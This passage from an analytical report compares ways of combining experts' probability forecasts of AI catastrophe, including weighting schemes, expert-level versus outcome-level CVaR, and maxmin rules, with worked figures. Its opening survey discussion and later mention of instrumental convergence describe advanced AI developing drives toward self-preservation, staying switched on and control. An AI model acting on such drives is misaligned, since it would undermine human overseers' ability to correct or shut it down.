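Field also found two outlooks among 111 AI experts, who rated their agreement with nine statements about AI. Those who thought future AI systems would be mere tools also tended to think people could always switch them off and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. Others expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and tended to want researchers to worry about catastrophe. Field calls these the "controllable tool" and "uncontrollable agent" perspectives.

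The evidence that experts form two separate groups is weaker than these labels suggest. Field's clusters are sets of correlated statements, and the same correlations would appear if experts were spread evenly along a single scale from unworried to very worried. In the survey, 43 per cent agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20 per cent agreed with both. The 2023 study had two distinct groups only because it was designed that way.

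Field's respondents rated statements and did not give probabilities, so their answers cannot go into the formula. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Those answers cannot go into the formula either, because a respondent could favour a slowdown whether they put the risk at 2 per cent or 50 per cent.

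### Three ways to set the base weights

Equal weights, which the official has used so far, give whoever chose the panel considerable influence over the result. The climate scientist Kirsten Zickfeld and co-authors, who collected experts' judgements about global warming, remarked that scientific truth is not settled by voting. If seven of ten experts consider a catastrophe unlikely, the reason may be that the official invited more sceptics.

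Track records provide little evidence of how well forecasters can predict catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* counts 38 questions with known outcomes out of the 172 in the 2022 tournament. Superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well on these overall, which supports equal weights for the two groups. Todd's comparison covers only AI progress and favours the AI experts. The results are compatible, since the tournament questions also covered topics such as renewable energy and nuclear weapons. But if 38 independent events each had a 1 per cent chance of happening, there would be a 68 per cent chance that none of them happened, so the record would probably not distinguish a forecaster who said 1 per cent from one who said 0.1 per cent, a tenfold difference in estimated risk.

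It is also unclear which kind of knowledge should be given extra weight. In Field's survey, the least concerned experts knew the least about AI safety. Some 63 per cent of all respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue similar sub-goals, such as staying switched on. The most concerned experts were slightly less familiar with practical machine learning. Weighting by knowledge of AI safety would therefore tend to raise the average forecast, while weighting by engineering knowledge would tend to lower it.

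The official could instead give each camp half the weight and divide it equally among the camp's members. This stops the larger camp from dominating the average just because it has more members, but someone has to draw the line between the camps. On the ten-expert panel, a line between 2 and 5 per cent puts five experts on each side and leaves the average at 9.9 per cent. Moving the line to between 5 and 10 per cent raises the average to 15.1 per cent, and moving it to between 10 and 25 per cent raises it to 20.2 per cent.

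The next table shows how several choices of base weights affect the average forecast and expert-level CVaR with a cap factor of 2.

| Base weights | Average forecast | Expert-level CVaR, *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 9.9% | 19.0% |
| Double for the five lowest forecasts | 6.8% | 13.3% |
| Double for the five highest forecasts | 12.9% | 23.7% |
| Half to each camp, with the line between 5% and 10% | 15.1% | 28.3% |

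The last figure, 28.3 per cent, is the average of the three experts in the more pessimistic camp. When that camp holds half the base weight, a cap factor of 2 allows its share to double to the full weight, leaving the other seven experts with no influence. An official who chose camp weights to be fair to both sides may not expect this.

### Shared sources and selective invitations

How researchers recruit experts can change the figures as much as any weighting rule. Rosenberg and colleagues found their concerned participants through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, and through the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk. Field emailed 1,090 people and about a tenth replied. Most of the safety researchers among them came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*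 (2026), the audience at a Harvard event put the risk at 50.5 per cent on average beforehand, compared with 16.2 per cent among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. People who attend such an event probably worry more than most, but the gap may also reflect slight differences between the questions and the more than two years between the surveys.

Experts who rely on the same source can give one analysis too much weight. Suppose two colleagues of the expert at 50 per cent join the ten-expert panel, and both took their figure from that expert's analysis. With equal weights for all twelve members and a cap factor of 2, expert-level CVaR rises from 19 to 31.7 per cent, although the new members add no new information. The cap doesn't prevent this because it limits the influence of each person rather than each analysis. If the three colleagues share one expert's weight, the result stays at 19 per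 cent. The official should ask experts where their figures come from and let those who rely on the same analysis share a weight.

AI models are an extreme case. Kauk asked 241 language models the question from the 2023 survey, and their average estimate of the risk was 10.2 per cent. The middle 90 per cent of their answers lay between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. About 18 per cent of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, which fits Kauk's view that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements. If the official added all 241 to the ten human experts with equal weights, the models would hold 96 per cent of the weight, and the average would lie between about 9.8 and 13.8 per cent whatever the humans forecast.

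The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to reduce such duplication in an automated forecast launched in September 2026, which takes the median of four leading models and allows only one from each model family. The median was a 6 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, with individual forecasts from 1.5 to 7.5 per cent. All four models came from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, so they may still share training methods and data.

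Discussion also makes experts less independent. Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading each other's. This can clear up misunderstandings, but by the last round an expert's answer partly reflects the rest of the panel. An official who runs such a process should also keep the first-round answers.

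The amount of evidence experts share affects how to combine their forecasts as well as how to weight them. Lohn distinguishes between experts who bring independent evidence and experts who interpret the same evidence differently. For independent evidence, one standard method multiplies the experts' probabilities of catastrophe together, does the same for their probabilities of no catastrophe, and rescales the two products so that they add up to 1. Two experts at 15 and 20 per cent then give a combined probability of 4.2 per cent, lower than either, because each adds to the evidence against catastrophe. Applied to the ten-expert panel, the method gives about one chance in ten million billion, which is absurd for experts who have read much the same papers.

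When experts share evidence, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which uses geometric means in place of products and gives 2.5 per cent for the panel. Taking the ordinary average assumes that one of the experts is right. Expert-level CVaR shifts weight within that average, so it relies on the same assumption.

### Whether the probabilities are too unreliable to use

Some critics would not weight the forecasts at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base decisions on them. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and an astronomer can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike from physics. Neither method works for extinction caused by AI, because it has no precedent and nobody has a tested theory of it. Forecasters must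 therefore rely on personal judgement, and their record on resolved questions cannot validate that judgement for events this rare. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates.

The usual reply is that the official must set a budget anyway, and that any budget, including zero, assumes a probability even if the official refuses to state it. In Jones's baseline case, the best budget for a risk of 0.5 per cent is much too small for a risk of 1 per cent. This reply holds for large budgets, but cheap measures may be worthwhile even at the sceptics' figures, and the critics are right that the official can decide on those without a precise forecast. One of the sceptics in the 2023 study thought the policy response should be the same whether the chance of 60 per cent of humanity dying was 1 per cent or 25 per cent.

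If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, CVaR has no reliable forecasts to start from. The cap factor limits how far the official may depart from the base weights, but it does not correct the forecasts. Suppose the expert at 50 per cent was only expressing a strong feeling and might as easily have said 5 per cent. That change alone would cut expert-level CVaR at *k* = 2 from 19 to 10 per cent. Jones's model would then give a very different budget, and no choice of *k* could show which result to trust.

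### Belief and Plausibility

A single probability doesn't show how much is unknown, so Lohn proposes that experts report two other numbers, Belief and Plausibility. Belief is the strength of the evidence that catastrophe will happen. Plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence that it will not. The difference between them measures ignorance. In Lohn's example, a witness who is 80 per cent reliable accuses a man of murder. The testimony supports a Belief of 0.8 in his guilt, but the remaining 0.2 is not evidence of his innocence, so the Plausibility of his guilt is 1.

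Ordinary base weights cannot represent this kind of doubt. If the official decides that all ten experts are only 30 per cent reliable, the weights must still add up to 1, so each remains 0.1 and the capped rule still gives 19 per cent. In Lohn's system, the official would multiply each expert's evidence on both sides by 0.3 and count the other 0.7 as ignorance.

If Lohn is right, expert-level CVaR measures the smaller part of the uncertainty. For example, if each panel member has an ignorance share of one half, and the evidence for and against catastrophe is in the proportion implied by that member's forecast, the average Belief is 4.9 per cent and the average Plausibility is 54.9 per cent. Applying the capped rule with *k* = 2 to each raises them to 9.5 and 59.5 per cent. The gap of 50 percentage points between Belief and Plausibility is about eleven times the change the cap makes.

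But the new numbers are no easier to obtain. Lohn concedes that they too are "attempts to quantify the unknowable" and that experts have had less practice in estimating them. The results also depend heavily on what an analyst assumes about anything the experts left unsaid. For example, the earlier figures of 15 and 20 per cent can be read as the strength of the two experts' evidence for catastrophe. If the analyst treats the remainder of each figure as ignorance, the combined Belief is 0.32 and the combined Plausibility is 1. If the analyst treats it as evidence against catastrophe, Dempster's rule, a standard method for combining such evidence, gives 0.042 for both Belief and Plausibility. Under the same assumption, Yager's rule, which treats conflict between the experts as ignorance, gives a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32.

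Belief and Plausibility also don't determine a budget alone. An official who plans for the Plausibility is close to assuming the worst, while one who plans for the Belief may ignore a danger merely because nobody has studied it. But the two extra questions take little effort to ask, and with the answers the official can apply the capped rule once to the experts' Beliefs and once to their Plausibilities, and see whether the two results lead to different budgets.

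## Choosing whether to reweight outcomes or experts

The official now has forecasts that all answer the same question and a base weight for each expert, but still has to decide whether the cap applies to outcomes or experts. In the dual representation, CVaR limits each probability to *k* times its value under a reference distribution *P*, but the experts disagree about what *P* is for an AI catastrophe.

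The official can supply a reference distribution in two main ways. Outcome-level CVaR averages the forecasts, treats the average as the probability of catastrophe, and then shifts probability from "no catastrophe" to "catastrophe". Expert-level CVaR uses the base weights as the reference distribution, leaves the forecasts unchanged, and shifts weight from the less worried experts to the more worried ones. On the ten-expert panel at α = 0.9, the outcome-level method gives a 98.7 per cent probability of catastrophe and the expert-level method gives 50 per cent.

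### Averaging first and reweighting the outcomes

Cuchiero, Gazzani and Klein (2022), in *Risk measures under model uncertainty*, build a reference distribution by mixing financial models, with weights that can represent a regulator's beliefs. The average forecast is a mixture of this kind. One danger of relying on a single expert is that no reweighting can raise a forecast of zero. The average avoids this danger unless every expert with a positive base weight forecasts zero.

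For the panel, the mixture probability of catastrophe is 9.87 per cent. The formula for a single catastrophe, min(*kp*, 1), then gives 19.7 per cent at α = 0.5 (*k* = 2), 49.4 per cent at α = 0.8 (*k* = 5) and 98.7 per cent at α = 0.9 (*k* = 10).

The last figure is almost twice the highest forecast. No weighting of the ten experts could produce it, so the rule must be changing the forecasts themselves. The average is the sum of the experts' weighted contributions. The expert at 50 per cent has a tenth of the weight, and so contributes 5 percentage points of catastrophe and 5 of no catastrophe. With *k* = 2, the 5 points of catastrophe become 10. If the official shrinks all the probability of no catastrophe in the same proportion, the other 5 points become about 4.5. The official is then treating a forecast of 50 per cent as one of about 69 per cent. With *k* = 10, the same calculation turns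 a forecast of 0.1 per cent into one of about 41 per cent.

The results don't depend on whether the experts disagree, because the formula uses only their average. If all ten had said 9.87 per cent, the results would still be 19.7, 49.4 and 98.7 per cent.

### Reweighting the experts

Write *pᵢ* for the forecast of expert *i*, *bᵢ* for that expert's base weight and *wᵢ* for the new weight. Then

expert-level CVaR = max of Σ *wᵢpᵢ*, over all weights with 0 ≤ *wᵢ* ≤ *k* × *bᵢ* and Σ *wᵢ* = 1.

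The official assigns weight from the highest forecast down, just as the city assigned probability from the worst storm down. The results for *k* = 2 and *k* = 10 are again 19 and 50 per cent. With *k* = 5, the top two experts get 0.5 each, which gives 37.5 per cent. With *k* = 4, the top two get 0.4 each and the third gets the remaining 0.2, which gives 0.4 × 50 + 0.4 × 25 + 0.2 × 10 = 32 per cent.

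The minimisation formula gives the same answers when the forecasts replace the losses. For *k* = 2, the best threshold *t* is 5 per cent, and the formula gives 5 + 2 × 0.1 × (45 + 20 + 5) = 19 per cent.

If all ten experts forecast 9.87 per cent, expert-level CVaR is 9.87 per cent for every *k*, because moving weight between identical forecasts does not change their average. The entire increase from 9.87 to 19 per cent on the real panel therefore comes from disagreement among the experts.

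Researchers in operations research and finance already use this form of CVaR, with statistical models in place of experts. Wu, Zhu and Zhou (2016), in *A Bayesian Risk Approach to Data-driven Stochastic Optimization*, weight each model by its probability given the data, then apply CVaR to the models' expected costs. They present this as a middle ground between ignoring doubts about the model and considering only the worst case. *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes* (2021) starts from the same formula. Qian, Wang and Wen (2015), in *A Composite Risk Measure Framework for Decision Making under Uncertainty*, study a "CVaR-Expectation" model of this type and test it on investment portfolios. Kou and Peng (2014), in *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk*, give a more general rule that takes the largest weighted average over any chosen set of weightings. Expert-level CVaR is the case in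 which that set contains every weighting within the cap.

Wu and colleagues also prove that, under certain technical conditions, their CVaR figure approaches the true expected cost as data accumulate. The extra margin for caution shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations, so four times as much data halves it. The margin in outcome-level CVaR does not shrink this way. An official who learned that the true probability was exactly 9.87 per cent would still get 98.7 per cent at *k* = 10. The parallel with experts is imperfect, because the official's base weights do not come from a growing record of catastrophes, but the expert-level margin also exists to cover uncertainty about the right probability and disappears once that probability is known.

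### The order of the figures

Expert-level CVaR always lies between the average forecast and the highest forecast, and it never exceeds outcome-level CVaR. The proof takes three short steps.

The base weights satisfy the cap, because *k* is at least 1. The largest permitted weighted forecast is therefore at least as high as the average forecast. It cannot be higher than the highest forecast, because a weighted average never exceeds the largest value in it.

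For the comparison with outcome-level CVaR, let *p̄* be the average forecast. No new weight is more than *k* times the base weight, so for every permitted weighting

Σ *wᵢpᵢ* ≤ Σ *k* × *bᵢpᵢ* = *k* × *p̄*.

The left side is an average of probabilities, so it is also at most 1. Expert-level CVaR is therefore at most min(*k* × *p̄*, 1), which is outcome-level CVaR.

The same inequality holds when catastrophes vary in size. A capped reweighting of the experts never gives any outcome more than *k* times its average probability, so the distributions allowed by outcome-level CVaR include the resulting one, along with many others.

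Below saturation, the gap between the two figures is *k* times the amount that the dropped forecasts, those of the less worried experts, contribute to the average. With *k* = 2, the official drops the five lowest forecasts, which contribute 0.37 points, so the gap is 0.74 points. With *k* = 10, the official drops the nine lowest, which contribute 4.87 points, so the gap is 48.7 points.

The gap can also be zero. The next table compares expert-level CVaR for three panels whose average forecast is 9.87 per cent.

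| Panel | *k* = 2 | *k* = 5 | *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten experts at 9.87% | 9.9% | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| The ten-expert panel | 19.0% | 37.5% | 50.0% |
| Nine experts at 0%, one at 98.7% | 19.7% | 49.4% | 98.7% |

The bottom row matches outcome-level CVaR, which is the same for all three panels. This match holds for any completely polarised panel. If experts with a total base weight of *p̄* are certain that catastrophe will happen, and the rest are certain that it will not, expert-level CVaR is min(*k* × *p̄*, 1). Outcome-level CVaR gives the same figure for every panel whose weighted average forecast is *p̄*, even a unanimous one.

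### Saturation

At α = 0.9, outcome-level CVaR reaches its maximum of 100 per cent once the average forecast reaches 10 per cent. Below that threshold, each one-point cut in the average forecast lowers CVaR by ten points. A safety programme that cuts the average from 9 to 8 per cent lowers CVaR from 90 to 80 per cent, so the official would pay generously for it. A programme that cuts the average from 40 to 11 per cent leaves CVaR at 100 per cent, so the official would pay nothing for it.

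The panel's average is just below this threshold. If the expert at 50 per cent moved to 52, the average would pass 10 per cent and CVaR would reach its maximum. Raising α to be more cautious makes the problem worse because it lowers the threshold.

CVaR saturates later if losses are graded by severity. Suppose the 9.87 per cent consists of a 2 per cent chance of extinction, with a loss of 1, and a 7.87 per cent chance of a disaster a tenth as bad. At α = 0.9, CVaR is (2 × 1 + 7.87 × 0.1) ÷ 10, or about 0.28, and it responds to a change in either probability. It reaches 1 only when the chance of extinction reaches 10 per cent. But the official would then need a separate forecast for each size of disaster, and the experts would probably disagree about those too.

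Expert-level CVaR has no ceiling of this kind. If a programme cuts every forecast by a twelfth, the CVaR falls by a twelfth, whatever its starting value. On the panel, it stops rising with *k* once *k* reaches 10, because the most pessimistic expert already has all the weight, but a reduction in that expert's forecast still lowers the CVaR by the same amount.

It has a different weakness, which is that it gives no credit for reductions that only the excluded experts expect. With *k* = 2, this matters little, since halving the five lowest forecasts would lower the average by less than 0.2 points. With *k* = 10, a programme could lower the average by 2.4 points by halving every forecast except the highest and still get no credit.

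### CVaR under each expert

The official could also compute CVaR separately from each expert's forecast and take the largest result. Wang and Ziegel (2018) call this Max-ES in *Scenario-based Risk Evaluation*, where ES stands for expected shortfall. The panel's 50 per cent forecast has a CVaR of 100 per cent whenever *k* is at least 2, so Max-ES is 100 per cent at all three levels considered here.

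The method makes more sense in banking, where regulators require banks to calibrate CVaR to the most stressful twelve months in a long record. Wang and Ziegel tested it on a portfolio of Apple and Walmart shares and another of BMW and Siemens shares. When they used only the previous year's prices, CVaR swung between 2 and 9 per cent of the portfolio's value, and it would have left both portfolios seriously short of capital just before the 2007 financial crisis. The highest CVaR over the previous ten years stayed between 6 and 9 per cent. Those bad years happened and similar conditions could return, whereas the experts' forecasts are rival answers to one question, so two that differ can't both be right.

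Fadina, Liu and Wang (2021), in *A Framework for Measures of Risk under Uncertainty*, show that two assumptions and a convention force the decision-maker to take a maximum like this. The first assumption is that adding another possible distribution never lowers the assessed risk. The second is that if one loss is no riskier than another under every distribution, it is no riskier overall. The convention is that the assessed risk of a guaranteed loss is the size of that loss.

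The assumption about adding distributions is hard to accept when the distributions come from a panel of experts. Fadina and colleagues note that adding a scenario in which a loss looks safe may reasonably lower the assessed risk. If an eleventh expert joins the panel with a forecast of 0.1 per cent and all eleven have equal weights, expert-level CVaR at *k* = 2 falls from 19 to 17.5 per cent. Max-ES stays at 100 per cent however many experts with low forecasts join.

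Averaging the ten CVaRs is less extreme than taking the largest, but it handles disagreement strangely. At *k* = 10, the average is 43.7 per cent, whereas a unanimous panel at 9.87 per cent would give 98.7 per cent. Disagreement lowers the average because the CVaRs of the three highest forecasts are already at the ceiling and cannot rise further to offset the low ones.

Fadina and colleagues prove a general inequality behind this result: the CVaR of a mixture is at least as high as the average of the separate CVaRs. In their example, a manager mixes the forecasts of two analysts. They suggest that when the analysts disagree about the probability of a loss, the manager worries about the discrepancy and arrives at a higher figure than the average of the two assessments. But outcome-level CVaR does not respond to the disagreement itself, because the manager would get the same figure from two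 analysts who agreed on the average forecast. For a single catastrophe, the mixture gives a strictly higher figure than the average of the CVaRs only if one analyst's forecast is above 1/*k* and the other's is below it. At *k* = 10, for example, forecasts of 2 and 8 per cent have CVaRs of 20 and 80 per cent, which average 50 per cent, and the mixture also gives 50 per cent.

Qian and colleagues also study a "CVaR-CVaR" model, which computes CVaR under each distribution and then takes the CVaR of the results. With *k* = 2 at both stages, it gives 38 per cent for the panel, twice the expert-level figure, because the official is pessimistic about both the outcome and the experts.

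The table sets all these rules side by side. Its last column shows the result for ten experts who agree on 9.87 per cent.

| Rule | *k* = 2 | *k* = 5 | *k* = 10 | *k* = 10, unanimous panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average forecast | 9.9% | 9.9% | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| Expert-level CVaR | 19.0% | 37.5% | 50.0% | 9.9% |
| Average of the experts' CVaRs | 19.7% | 31.9% | 43.7% | 98.7% |
| Outcome-level CVaR | 19.7% | 49.4% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
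| CVaR at both stages | 38.0% | 100% | 100% | 98.7% |
| Max-ES | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.7% |

For a single catastrophe, Max-ES is never below outcome-level CVaR, because the highest forecast is never below the average. When losses vary in size, outcome-level CVaR can be higher. In a counterexample from Wang and Ziegel, one distribution gives a certain loss of 1, and another gives a one-in-four chance of a loss of 2 and otherwise no loss. At α = 0.5, each has a CVaR of 1, so Max-ES is 1. In an equal mixture of the two, the worst half of cases is made up of a 12.5 per cent chance of losing 2 and a 37.5 per cent chance of losing 1, so outcome-level CVaR is 1.25.

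### Aggregating first or evaluating first

Van Oosten and Wang classify rules for decisions under ambiguity by whether evaluation or aggregation comes first. In an evaluate-then-aggregate rule, the decision-maker scores an action under each possible distribution and then combines the scores. In an aggregate-then-evaluate rule, the decision-maker first settles on one distribution for the action and then scores the action under that distribution alone.

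Their version of Ellsberg's urn shows the difference. Someone considering a bet on blue could value the bet 61 times, once for each possible number of blue balls, and combine the results. Or they could settle on one chance of winning, say 25 per cent, and use it to value the bet. That chance need not obey the ordinary rules of probability. The same person might settle on 28 per cent for yellow, although blue and yellow together have a known chance of two thirds. The missing 14 percentage points reflect a dislike of ambiguity.

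Outcome-level CVaR aggregates first, using an ordinary average, so the combined probabilities still sum to 100%. In Van Oosten and Wang's framework, someone who aggregates this way does not react to ambiguity. The pessimism enters only at the evaluation step, as an attitude to known risks. Expert-level CVaR evaluates first. The official calculates the expected loss under each expert, then combines the ten results with CVaR. Max-ES also evaluates first, but it scores each expert's forecast with CVaR and then takes the maximum.

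Van Oosten and Wang's formal definitions fit the official's case imperfectly in two ways. First, they require the score to get strictly worse whenever the distribution does. A saturated CVaR is the same at a 12 per cent chance of catastrophe as at 50 per cent, so outcome-level CVaR and Max-ES fall outside the definitions. Second, with only one catastrophe to consider, the official could describe expert-level CVaR in either order, because settling on a 19 per cent chance of catastrophe and then taking the expected loss gives the same figure. The 19 per cent would apply only to actions that catastrophe makes worse. For a project that loses money only if catastrophe does not happen, the capped rule would give extra weight to the five most optimistic experts and put the chance of catastrophe at 0.74 per cent.

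### The version that responds to disagreement

Ellsberg's urn provides another test, with its 61 possible fillings as equally weighted experts and *k* = 2. Under outcome-level CVaR, the average chance of blue is one third, the same as the known chance of red, so the official is indifferent between betting on blue and betting on red. The official is also indifferent between "blue or yellow" and "red or yellow", and both results hold for any value of *k*.

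Under expert-level CVaR, the official judges a bet on blue by the half of the fillings with the fewest blue balls, which puts the chance of winning at about 16 per cent. The official therefore prefers red, at 33 per cent, and also prefers "blue or yellow", at 67 per cent, to "red or yellow", at about 50 per cent. These are the choices in Ellsberg's example. They reflect the same attitude as wanting to be more cautious because the experts disagree, and only the expert-level rule expresses it.

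Outcome-level CVaR instead addresses how cautious to be about a catastrophe whose probability everyone accepts. An official may well want extra caution there, because extinction is irreversible. But below saturation, multiplying the probability by *k* has the same effect as treating the catastrophe as *k* times worse. That judgement is clearer when expressed in the size of the loss, where others can question it and there is no ceiling.

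A rule that can exceed every forecast still has some appeal, because the experts have read much the same papers and may all be too optimistic. Expert-level CVaR offers no protection against that, because it never goes above the highest forecast. Outcome-level CVaR goes higher, but only by a factor that the official chose for other reasons and that reflects no evidence about shared mistakes.

The official can deal with this danger more openly by reserving some base weight for the possibility that the whole panel is wrong. Suppose an invented forecast of 80 per cent gets 5 per cent of the weight, and the ten experts share the rest equally. Expert-level CVaR at *k* = 2 then rises from 19 to 25.8 per cent. The official would have to defend both the 5 and the 80 per cent, but the cap limits the damage from a bad choice by holding the invented forecast to at most a tenth of the total weight.

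## Comparison with adopting the most pessimistic credible forecast

At *k* = 10, expert-level CVaR for the ten-expert panel equals the highest forecast, 50 per cent. An official who wants that much caution could drop the base weights and the cap and plan around the most pessimistic credible forecast. This approach has serious defenders, but its two versions can lead to opposite actions.

### The most worried expert and the worst case for each action

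Under the worst-forecast rule, the official finds the expert most worried about the present course, then does whatever would be best if that expert were right. The maxmin rule instead takes the worst forecast for each action separately, and these forecasts may come from different experts.

Suppose the choice is between letting AI development continue and pausing it, and two experts give these probabilities of catastrophe:

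| | Continue | Pause |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 20% | 15% |
| Expert 2 | 2% | 30% |
| Worst forecast for the action | 20% | 30% |

Expert 2 might think, for example, that a pause would hand the lead to less careful developers. Expert 1 is more worried about continuing and expects a pause to help, so an official following the worst-forecast rule pauses. Under the maxmin rule, the official compares the highest estimate for each option, 20 per cent for continuing and 30 per cent for pausing, and continues. The worst-forecast rule ignores Expert 2's 30 per cent, the highest estimate in the table, because Expert 2 is less worried about continuing.

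Like the maxmin rule, expert-level CVaR treats each action separately. With equal base weights, it favours continuing at every value of *k*. At *k* = 1.5, for example, it gives 15.5 per cent for continuing and about 26 per cent for pausing. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a similar measure for machine learning. It scores a policy by its average result over the models in which that policy does worst, so the worst models can differ between policies.

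To use either method, the official needs a forecast from every expert for every action. Athanassoglou and Bosetti had such forecasts for solar energy, because their experts estimated future costs with research spending at its current level, 50 per cent higher and doubled.

The worst-forecast and maxmin rules agree whenever the expert most worried about the present course is also the most worried about the action that expert would recommend. That expert considers every other action at least as bad, so the worst forecast for any other action is at least as high as the worst forecast for the recommended one. A prevention budget meets this condition if it cuts all the forecasts by the same proportion, but a pause or a ban may not, because it can create dangers of its own.

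More action is also not always the more cautious choice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes an example by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson in which a lake seems to be dying and nobody fully understands why. Adding iron acetate might save it but would harm animals that drink the water. Hansson sets the loss at 12 if the lake dies and 5 for the harm to animals. Scientists hold three opinions:

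| Opinion | Loss if treated | Loss if left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment will save the lake | 5 | 12 |
| The lake will recover anyway | 5 | 0 |
| The lake will die anyway | 17 | 12 |

The maxmin rule favors leaving the lake alone, because the worst figure for that option is 12, which is better than the 17 for treatment. Hansson regards this as the precautionary choice. The worst-forecast rule gives no answer, because two opinions are equally pessimistic about doing nothing but differ on treatment.

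The action with the lowest expert-level CVaR can be one that both averaging and the maxmin rule reject. In the lake example, with equal weights, the average loss is 9 with treatment and 8 without, so at *k* = 1 the official leaves the lake alone. At *k* = 1.5 the CVaR is 11 with treatment and 12 without, so the official treats it. At *k* = 3 the values are 17 and 12, so the official leaves it alone again.

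### The case for planning on the worst forecast

The economists Woodward and Bishop argued for this kind of caution in climate policy, as Athanassoglou and Bosetti recount. They added two stylised experts to William Nordhaus's economic model of climate change, one expecting moderate damage and the other catastrophic damage. They argued that a rational decision-maker would maximise the worst-case payoff and so follow the emissions path that is best if the pessimist is right. The possibility of learning the true damage later strengthened their conclusion.

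The argument applies only partly to AI. In Woodward and Bishop's study, the disputed features of the climate did not depend on policy, so the same expert could be the pessimist whatever governments did. Among the experts on the AI pause, who is the pessimist depends on the action. The study also had only two experts, so it could not show how to treat one pessimist whom nine colleagues contradict.

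A second attraction is that the maximum needs no base weights. Heal and Millner (2017), in *Uncertainty and Ambiguity in Environmental Economics*, explain why weights can be hard to justify. They plot twenty published probability distributions, all from respectable research groups, for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Combining them properly would require knowing how well each model predicts and how far the models depend on one another, since many use the same data and equations. Election forecasters can weight opinion polls by their past accuracy, but Heal and Millner see little prospect of doing the same for the economic damage from climate change, partly because the world has warmed only slightly so far and partly because a model that fits the past may still fail in the future.

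AI forecasters have even less of a track record on catastrophe. The most pessimistic credible forecast also stays the same when several experts repeat one analysis, whereas expert-level CVaR can give that analysis extra weight.

Few people defend planning for the worst as a general rule, because it can give up a great deal for a tiny gain in safety. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner would restrict it to cases that meet four conditions:

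- The probabilities are unknown or extremely insecure.
- The decision-maker cares little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The rejected options could have unacceptable outcomes.
- Only realistic threats count.

AI meets only some of these conditions. The probabilities are insecure, and extinction is unacceptable. But the official does care about the hospitals that the prevention money could otherwise pay for, and no budget guarantees an acceptable minimum. In Jones's baseline case, spending can remove at most half of the risk, so if the expert who puts the risk at 50 per cent is right, even the largest budget leaves a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe.

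That last point also shows why the official must apply the rule to forecasts, not outcomes. Catastrophe is possible under every budget, so the worst outcome of spending is to lose the money and have the catastrophe anyway. An official who looked only at outcomes would spend nothing, for the same reason that Hansson leaves the lake alone.

Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, calls AI a prime example of a technology for which governments should choose the policy with the best worst case, because its future is uncertain and most experts think the danger is substantial. Tokson cites a survey in which a majority of AI experts put the chance of extinction or its equivalent at 10 per cent or more. Field gives a lower figure for the largest survey, in which roughly 40 per cent of respondents put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10 per cent. Whichever figure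 is right, the appeal to a majority fits poorly with the maxmin rule, which would give the same answer if only one credible expert were worried.

The philosopher Huw Price argues instead from the fact that some errors do more harm than others. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) quotes a comparison between emergency rooms, which accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, and criminal courts, which let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price argues that dismissing a real threat of extinction would be so harmful that people who want to dismiss it should face a very high burden of proof. As a crude upper limit on acceptable risk, he suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights.

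This is a good argument against ignoring the worried experts, but it is not a reason to prefer the maximum to other rules. Even the panel's lowest forecast, 0.1 per cent, is ten thousand times Price's limit. The risk is far too high to dismiss whether the official plans for 9.87, 19 or 50 per cent. The harm from a mistake is already included in the size of the loss, so an official who also raises the probability for that reason counts it twice.

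Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, rejects precautionary rules for catastrophic risks as unjustified in theory and indeterminate in practice, and recommends that government agencies instead weigh costs against benefits using numerical estimates, adding a careful explanation in words when those estimates are shaky. The AI pause illustrates the indeterminacy, since an official told only to avoid catastrophe could cite Expert 1 for pausing or Expert 2 for continuing. The maxmin rule does give an answer, but only after the official has put a number on the risk each expert fears. An official who trusts those numbers enough to compare 20 with 30 per cent needs a further reason to ignore the rest of the panel's estimates.

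### Four tests on the ten-expert panel

The next table shows how far each figure moves when the panel's membership or its top forecast changes.

| Panel | Average | CVaR, *k* = 2 (α = 0.5) | CVaR, *k* = 5 (α = 0.8) | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten experts | 9.9% | 19.0% | 37.5% | 50% |
| Ten more experts at 0.1% | 5.0% | 9.9% | 22.5% | 50% |
| One more expert at 99% | 18.0% | 34.8% | 70.0% | 99% |
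| Without the top expert | 5.4% | 10.2% | 18.3% | 25% |
| Top forecast raised to 99% | 14.8% | 28.8% | 62.0% | 99% |

The most pessimistic forecast is the same however many experts share it. *Aggregation of Multiple Prior Opinions* (Crès, Gilboa and Vieille, 2010) gives the example of nine experts who put the probability of an event at 40 per cent and one who puts it at 10 per cent. The range of opinion would be the same if nine experts said 10 per cent and one said 40. If the event is a catastrophe, the maximum is 40 per cent for both panels. Expert-level CVaR at *k* = 5 is 40 per cent for the first panel and 25 per cent for the second.

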